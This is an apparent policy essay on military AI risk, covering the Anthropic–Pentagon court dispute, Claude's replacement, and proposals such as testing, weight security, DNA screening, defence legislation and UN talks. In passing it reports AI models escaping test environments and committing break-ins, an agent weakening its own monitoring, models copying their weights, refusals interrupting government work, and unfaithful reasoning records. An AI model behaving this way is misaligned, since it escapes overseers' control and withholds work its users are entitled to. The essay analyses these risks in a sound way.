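Hegseth had invoked two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence "slim". It was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on military systems. The government has since backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

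The government's remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, which it linked to the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against protected speech and should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin said the Pentagon could still buy its AI from another supplier.

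The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress was thinking of hostile states and saboteurs. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected this argument and held that the law does not require a bad motive. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad.

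Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonably restrictive. This is a serious objection, because software licences often restrict use, and a company that states its restrictions openly gives the customer a chance to decline the contract. Anthropic's request for a rehearing similarly argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

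The courts also disagreed about free speech, which differences between the laws can't explain. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and acted against it only when it refused a contract term. Lin gave more weight to the government's words and to its continued negotiations with a company it had just called a danger. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude, but not why Hegseth told contractors to cut ties with Anthropic even in work unrelated to the military. However, that order was before Lin, not the D.C. Circuit.

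The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon couldn't cause that, because they were only contract terms. Lin found that the company could neither enforce them through software nor directly see how the military used Claude. But refusals that a developer trains into a model can interrupt a task. Lin's order describes a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

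Every major supplier trains its models to refuse some requests, which is presumably why the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. The majority's worry is a good reason to test any model before relying on it in a war, but a much weaker reason to exclude only Anthropic.

### Removing Claude from Pentagon systems

The 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 2 September. Eight days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. The military had switched the Maven Smart System months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

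The military meanwhile kept using Claude, reportedly even to identify targets in Iran. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, though removing the model overnight during a war could also have been dangerous.

Michael admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever supplied it. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the military did replace most of its use of a deeply embedded model in about six months. Once it has several models in place, it can prevent any single company from holding up an operation by refusing a term, without calling anyone a security risk. Each developer then has less power to insist on limits.

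### The case for the government

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. An army also has to know before an operation whether its tools will work, and it can't negotiate with a supplier during combat. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority likewise wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the risks.

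The principle matters most when the company's limits are bad. For example, a company that does a lot of business in China might forbid the US military to use its model to defend Taiwan. Someone who likes Anthropic's two limits would probably not want every supplier to have the same power. Khlaaf, who wants much tighter controls on military AI, also told The Intercept that it was worrying to let private corporations make decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility.

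This is a strong argument for refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but it doesn't justify the designation, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later supported Anthropic in court, said the correct response was to "cancel the contract and walk away", according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A penalty of that size could deter other suppliers from stating limits, even when they have good technical reasons for them.

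### The case for the developer

Manufacturers routinely tell customers what their products can't safely do, such as how much weight a transport plane can carry, and those limits still apply when the customer is a democracy's military. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons is mostly a warning of this kind, and the models' failures in the company's own drone tests support it.

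But a warning about reliability goes out of date as models improve, and developers don't always know their models' limits. Anthropic's safety checks missed the reckless behaviour behind the break-ins of 2026. The company also knows much less about military operations than about its model. Amodei could not say what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab.

Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance needs a different defence, because a more reliable model would make such surveillance easier without making it safer. Anthropic has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Its better argument is that the law has gaps, and an "all lawful uses" clause allows whatever Congress has failed to prohibit. For example, the government can buy Americans' personal data without a warrant, and AI makes that data easy to analyse.

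Congress could close such gaps, but Axios reported in April that lawmakers were far from passing any limits on military AI. In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), procurement law expert Jessica Tillipman says that contracts are increasingly setting the rules instead. She doubts that this "regulation by contract" suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contracts are mostly secret, and the parties can change them without a public vote. They are a poor substitute for a law, though a company that declines to sell for a particular use does not stop Congress from passing one.

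The stronger arguments on both sides are compatible, since a developer can refuse to sell its model for certain uses and a government can refuse to buy it on those terms. Only Congress can set limits that bind the Pentagon whichever model it buys.

### How the military-use argument reads the dispute

For people who consider military use the gravest AI risk, Anthropic's limits are too narrow. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare doesn't cover decision-support systems, even if the person who approves each target spends only 20 seconds on it. The ban on surveillance protects only Americans, so it would not stop a military from using Claude to analyse phone calls in Iran and build a target list from them.

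Claude could have played the same part in Maven even if Hegseth had accepted both limits in February, since Amodei considered its use in Iran consistent with Anthropic's policies. OpenAI's terms would probably allow the same use. They rule out "high-stakes automated decisions", but OpenAI's example was social credit scoring, and the military can say that a person makes every decision to strike.

Anthropic could reply that removing the last person from the decision would be worse than keeping a hurried one. That is a fair defence of the limit on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't justify treating that limit as the main protection for civilians. To affect how the military actually used Claude, Anthropic would have needed different terms, such as a right to validate the model for compiling target lists or to learn how often officers rejected its suggestions. The Pentagon might have refused those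 terms too, but they would have drawn on what a developer knows best without giving Anthropic a veto over any operation.

### How the other two arguments read it

Biosecurity specialists have less at stake in the dispute, because a terrorist could use a chatbot without negotiating a contract with Anthropic. They would care more about the "minimal refusal rates". The D.C. Circuit opinion mentions that Anthropic prevents Claude from helping to make CBRN weapons, and on the majority's broad reading of "manipulate", even that safeguard might count as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon is unlikely to make that argument about biological or chemical weapons, which treaties forbid the United States to build. But a military laboratory working on defences against pathogens asks many of the same questions as an attacker and would want a model that answers them. A thief or a disloyal employee could then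 misuse that model.

The loss-of-control argument partly supports each side. Many alignment researchers would agree with Anthropic that nobody should hand lethal decisions to a model they can't fully predict. The judges who ruled against Anthropic also stressed this unpredictability. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that replaced Claude are also black boxes, and the Pentagon has bought at least one of them on looser terms.

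A model that follows its developer's values over its user's lawful orders is harder for that user to control. An alignment researcher could therefore sympathise with an army that wants to know exactly when a model will refuse. The Pentagon's move to several suppliers may help, since an army that suspects one model of pursuing the wrong goals can switch it off more readily if it has another to use.

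## Which policies each view makes urgent

Some policies reduce only one of the three dangers, and a few reduce all of them. The table gives rough judgements of what the main proposals would achieve if governments and companies carried them out properly.

| Policy | How it works | Military harm | CBRN attacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and legal review of decision-support systems | An army shows that a system is reliable before using it on targets | Large reduction | No effect | Some reduction, if testers look for wrong goals |
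| Separate, traceable military models | The army knows where the training data came from | Some reduction, mainly in sabotage | No effect | Unclear, since fewer outsiders could inspect them |
| Limits on personal data | Developers can't train on it, or brokers can't sell it | Less surveillance, mostly from limits on sales | No effect | No effect |
| Halt to AI in the kill chain | Companies stop selling it and armies stop using it | Large reduction, but AI checks on targets go too | No effect | Some reduction |
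| CBRN testing and access limits | Developers look for dangerous abilities and restrict who can use them | No effect | Large reduction, for closed models | Little effect |
| Security for model weights | Thieves can't copy a model | Hinders rival armies | Some reduction | Some reduction |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers refuse dangerous sequences | No effect | Large reduction, against small groups | Little effect |
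| Limits on the pace of development | Developers train new models less often or at a smaller scale | Some delay | Some delay | Large reduction, if rivals comply |
| Incident reporting | Users and developers record failures and near misses | Some reduction | Some reduction | Some reduction |
| Human control of nuclear launch | No AI system can decide to launch | Lower risk of nuclear war | No effect on terrorists | Some reduction |

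### Rules for armed forces

If military use is the gravest risk, rules for decision-support systems are the most urgent, because these systems already influence strikes and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover them. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, calls for governments to prove that such a system can work within the laws of war before they use it. It also calls for armies to test the model together with the officers, data, chain of command and pace of work, since a model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do badly when officers have seconds to judge each answer.

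For such a test, an army would need roughly 1,100 cases to measure an error rate of about 3% to within one percentage point. At five minutes per case, ten reviewers could divide the work and finish in just over nine hours. Finding 1,100 sites whose true use is known would take much longer, but the army could reuse most of them to test the next model, as long as it kept them secret from developers.

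Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also require suppliers, as a condition of purchase, to provide a system that keeps a faithful, readable record of its reasoning and to declare any limits on how well people can interpret it. Faithfulness is the hard part, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer.

Shoker and Dorsey add a legal argument that supporters of military AI might welcome. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions, and better technology can make more precautions feasible. If software can compare a target with recent maps in minutes, an army that owns it may have a duty to use it.

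The proposals in *Mind the Gap* would do less for civilians abroad. Limits on selling personal data would mostly protect people from surveillance at home, and removing such data from training sets wouldn't correct an outdated map. Traceability rules would make sabotage harder.

Reporting on civilian harm requires staff, but the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon claims that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently verified this and that a faster check isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, reviewers lack time more than anything else, so the tool could be valuable if it is also accurate.

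### The call to halt AI in the kill chain

The most far-reaching proposal is that states stop using AI in targeting and disclose how they use it in war. It comes from Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, signed by 137 organisations, including Amnesty International, and 165 individuals, many of them Google employees. The statement was published on 15 June 2026, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*.

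The signatories ask companies to stop selling decision-support systems for targeting. They also ask them not to sell language models for any military decision-making, even for non-lethal purposes, until accountability and meaningful human control are possible. These demands go much further than either of the limits Anthropic defended against the Pentagon, and would have kept Claude out of the Maven Smart System.

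A halt would probably save lives by slowing a bombing campaign. The signatories cite reports that Israel and the United States struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours, a pace that staff would struggle to match by hand. But they go too far in arguing that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm. An up-to-date record would probably have saved the school in Minab, with or without AI. A complete halt would also remove software that checks targets for such mistakes.

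Companies could refuse to sell models to militaries before any treaty exists, but the Pentagon replaced Claude in about six months. A boycott by one or two suppliers would therefore do little to protect civilians. A boycott that included every leading American developer would do much more, though an army could still adapt a model with published weights.

### Obstacles for attackers

People who see weapons of mass destruction as the gravest AI risk care most about the period before a model's release. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in the model during that period can still add filters, limit access to approved laboratories or withhold the model. After release, it can add filters or limit access only if it still controls the weights.

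Security for model weights protects all these safeguards, because a thief can train a stolen model to stop refusing harmful requests. It is also one of the few measures here that could hinder an AI system directly, because a model trying to copy itself to another computer has to get its weights past the same defences. Defences that stop a criminal may not stop a state's intelligence service, and a government that wants a foreign model for its army has a strong motive to steal one.

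Screening of DNA orders works best when it is compulsory. If suppliers with 90% of the market screen their orders, an attacker can still buy from one of the others, so voluntary screening can stop far fewer than 90% of attackers. An attacker can also split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, each of which sees only a harmless piece. A law could require every supplier to screen orders and share information about suspicious ones. It would not affect air strikes, but it would also place no burden on armies, so people who rank military use as the gravest risk have little reason to oppose it.

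### Limits on developers

If loss of control is the gravest risk, outside evaluation is urgent because developers' own tests have missed serious misbehaviour. METR's review of Anthropic is a start, but it depended on the company's cooperation. A law could give evaluators access that a company can't withdraw, and require the company to respond to their findings before it gives a model more freedom to act.

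Requiring containment would be a cheaper policy. After OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language to a federal AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its own four break-ins, which suggests that such a rule would be useful for current models. It would protect less against a future model that could persuade a person to let it out.

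A government could slow development to give safety research time to catch up, either by capping the computation used in training or by requiring developers to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. The benefit depends on how people use the extra time. A six-month pause in training would achieve little if researchers spent it preparing a larger training run.

A country that slows down alone may simply lose its lead, so advocates usually want an international agreement. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the developer could do it in the same time with a tenth as many chips, which would be harder for inspectors to find. An agreement would therefore need limits that fall as methods improve, and a way to monitor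 research as well as hardware.

Military use makes such an agreement harder to reach, because governments let outsiders inspect a commercial data centre more readily than one that also runs a targeting system. Someone who ranks loss of control first therefore has their own reason to keep military work separate from the largest training runs.

### Early government access to new models

President Donald Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

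The order creates a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars using this section to create a compulsory licence.

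Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form", but a developer may still find it hard to decline. Shoker and Dorsey note that the government used export control laws against Anthropic's Fable model, which they think is hard to reconcile with an order based on voluntary compliance.

Early access could help the government test for CBRN risks. Federal laboratories have secret knowledge of nuclear weapons that a company couldn't legally use in its own tests. But the order's benchmark measures hacking, so the order might not cover a model that was brilliant at virology but mediocre at hacking. Thirty days' access would also be too short for a practical trial like Active Site's, in which novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. An earlier draft would have allowed such a trial by giving the government up to 90 days' access, according to BGR Group's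 *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days.

The same access could increase military use. The NSA, which decides whether a model is dangerous, is part of the Department of War, one of the government's most eager customers for such models. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to revise their purchasing rules for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. The Pentagon already wanted new models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release. Officials could meet that deadline much more easily if they had studied a model for a month beforehand.

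People who worry about military use could support testing and still object to who does it. The signed order added the secretary of commerce to the consultations, and Congress could go further by putting a civilian agency in charge. Congress could also bar testers from passing an unreleased model to operational units. Neither change would make the tests less useful for biosecurity, although a civilian agency would need staff with access to military secrets.

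### Who gains from limits on published weights

A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would slow some attackers. It would also leave those models with a few companies and the governments that buy from them. The public would get a filtered version, while an army could negotiate for one that refused fewer requests. Independent researchers, smaller countries and other companies would depend on terms set by those companies and governments.

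For someone who fears military surveillance above all, that concentration is a serious drawback. But published weights also help armies, because any army can run such a model in secret, without a contract or a usage policy. Chinese researchers did much the same when they built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. A ban on publishing weights might therefore hurt weaker armies and independent researchers most.

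The disagreement is narrower for biology. A developer can exclude data on dangerous viruses before training and publish the rest of the model, as the makers of Evo 2 did, though other researchers partly restored what was missing. It can also delay publication until outside testers have finished. Either measure would leave most openly available AI unaffected. A general ban on open publication would restrict far more, and its benefit would last only until another developer published a similar model.

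US defence law already restricts some models, though for a different reason. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 bars the government from using certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's, but it does not stop a terrorist from downloading them.

### Separate military models and outside scrutiny

An army with its own model could document the training data and make it harder for an enemy to practise attacks, since there would be no public version. But outsiders would also lose the chance to test the model. Anyone can open an account with a commercial model, so Vals AI was able to test how readily such models mark civilians as targets, but it couldn't have tested a secret model on a classified network.

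Separating military models from commercial ones might also cut the army off from discoveries about the commercial models. Anthropic found signs of recklessness in its models by searching its own records and rerunning the incidents. A military model trained by similar methods might have the same fault, but fewer people would be looking for it.

Outside testers with security clearances could reduce this problem. They could examine the model in secret and publish results that don't reveal how to defeat it, such as how often it mistakes a school for a barracks. The Pentagon also has its own office for realistic testing, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The Senate's draft defence bill would give that office more AI systems to check, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would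 cut the office's funding by two thirds.

### The danger of adopting AI slowly

Safeguards can lead to deaths if they leave a country unable to defend itself. An enemy that finds targets faster can destroy artillery and air defences before they fire. It may also be more willing to start a war against an army it considers backward. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth summed up this argument in a January memo as "speed wins". A small democracy facing a larger neighbour could make the same case without any enthusiasm for war.

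Part of the reply is that a fixed testing delay doesn't grow. Suppose two armies can buy equally good models on the day of release, and one starts using each model after 30 days while the other tests it for 120 days first. The second army stays 90 days behind. That gap could still matter a great deal. The heaviest US bombing of Iran lasted about 38 days, so a war could be over before the second army started using the newest model. The lag also matters more when models improve faster.

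However, armies don't have to delay every use. Clerks can use a new model on the first day, as can analysts checking existing target files for errors. Armies can reserve the long tests for systems that propose targets or act without supervision. They can also prepare test cases in peacetime to shorten the delay in war.

Moving fast also has military drawbacks. A system that misidentifies targets wastes munitions and may kill friendly troops, and an enemy that knows the system's weaknesses can exploit them. US forces nearly boarded the Chinese ship because of the false report. The Pentagon rushed to rely on a single model, so it faced months of work when it fell out with the supplier.

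The argument for speed is therefore strongest for narrow tools that have passed realistic tests, and weakest for giving an untested general model authority over targets. It is also a fairly weak argument against keeping records and reporting incidents, which take little time during an operation and help an army learn which of its tools work.

### US defence legislation

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) almost every year, so it is a common vehicle for rules on military AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. These four matter most here:

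| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons | 30 days after each waiver |
| 1513 | Write security standards for AI, covering data poisoning, tampering and insider threats, and apply them to contractors | Progress report by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Create a standard way to assess AI models, then assess all major systems | 1 June 2027 for the method, 1 January 2028 for the assessments |
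| 1535 | Set up a committee to prepare for advanced AI, including systems that match people at most mental work | Report by 31 January 2027 |

Section 1533 comes closest to independent testing, but it has two weaknesses. A model could reach the forces within 30 days of release and be obsolete long before the 2028 deadline. A system also counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. In the Scarlet Dragon exercise, 20 soldiers did the targeting work of 2,000, so a system with far fewer than 500 users could still influence many strikes.

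Section 1535 addresses concerns about loss of control by requiring a committee to propose technical guardrails and ways to preserve human decision-making. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and only has to meet once every three months. It was due to be created by 1 April, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by 30 June. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee's creation, so it may well have met.

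According to Lawfare, the act also requires intelligence agencies to track the safety and efficacy of their AI. The Pentagon's strategy, by contrast, aims for an "AI-first" fighting force. Section 1513 at least requires officials to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

For fiscal year 2027, both chambers' drafts went further. The House draft would require guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover decision support, the largest gap in existing policy. The Pentagon would have a year to update its rules and would need procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The House Armed Services Committee's section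 list puts this update directly after a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

The Senate committee wrote more of the rules into the bill itself. Its draft would require:

- ways for people to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- realistic tests against enemies who adapt;
- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

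The text would also forbid AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, and Republicans on the committee accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, so the text is hardly an attempt to keep AI out of war. Its protections against domestic surveillance are vaguer than those in other Democratic bills.

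The House passed its version on 22 July, and in October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final rules on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from the drafts, so the drafts indicate what each chamber wanted but not what the law will require.

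Trump has also ordered changes without Congress. His June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and requires a review every year after that. An annual review suits a fast-moving technology, but a later secretary can rewrite a directive far more easily than a statute can be changed.

### The UN talks

The older of two sets of United Nations talks on military AI concerns autonomous weapons and takes place under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its group of experts had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so negotiations would have had to follow even if it succeeded completely. It also decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

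The newer talks cover military AI more broadly, including decision support. States discussed the subject in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urged them to clarify how existing law applies and identify where they need new law. It warned that civilians could become less protected as states accept less human judgement and substitute a program's probabilities for legal assessment.

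The newer talks matter more for the military-use argument, because a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave systems like Maven untouched. But a narrow treaty would be easier to agree on and to check. Inspectors can examine a weapon, but they would find it hard to establish how long a foreign officer thought before approving a target.

### Policies that serve all three views

People who rank these risks differently could all support independent testing before high-stakes use, because the same team can often test for several dangers. With proper access to a model, an evaluator could check whether it mistakes civilians for soldiers, helps fix a virology protocol or continues a cyberattack despite signs that the target is a real company. These tests need different specialists but can share the most expensive resources, such as secure computers and legal access to the model. The results should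 determine which uses of the model are allowed. A model that fails as a targeting adviser may still be suitable for translation, and one that can give dangerous virology advice may be safe for approved laboratories to use.

Incident reporting also helps people who disagree about the future, because the reports could show that some of them are wrong. The list of "materially concerning model behavior" in the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, includes abilities related to chemical or biological weapons, deception and unauthorised action. The false report about the Chinese ship would belong in the Senate's proposed repository as a near miss, and so would a case of an agent weakening its own monitoring in a military system, even if nobody got hurt.

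A repository that only the Pentagon can read would be much less useful, because developers need to know when their models fail in military work. The Pentagon also needs to know when the same models misbehave elsewhere. The two sides could exchange descriptions of the faulty behaviour without revealing targets or customers' data.

Human control of nuclear launch is the easiest of the three to agree on, because several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have already promised it. It would prevent a faulty or misaligned system from starting a nuclear war by itself. It does nothing about engineered pathogens, so people who consider those the gravest risk would support it mainly because a nuclear war could kill as many people as a pandemic.

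The Senate's draft ban on AI use covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons but not the choice of targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also bar AI from choosing targets. Neither would stop a president from acting on a false warning that an AI system produced. A further rule could require a person to confirm any AI-generated warning with a source that doesn't depend on the same software. This would use some of the half hour a president might have to decide, but it would give someone a chance to doubt the warning independently, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.
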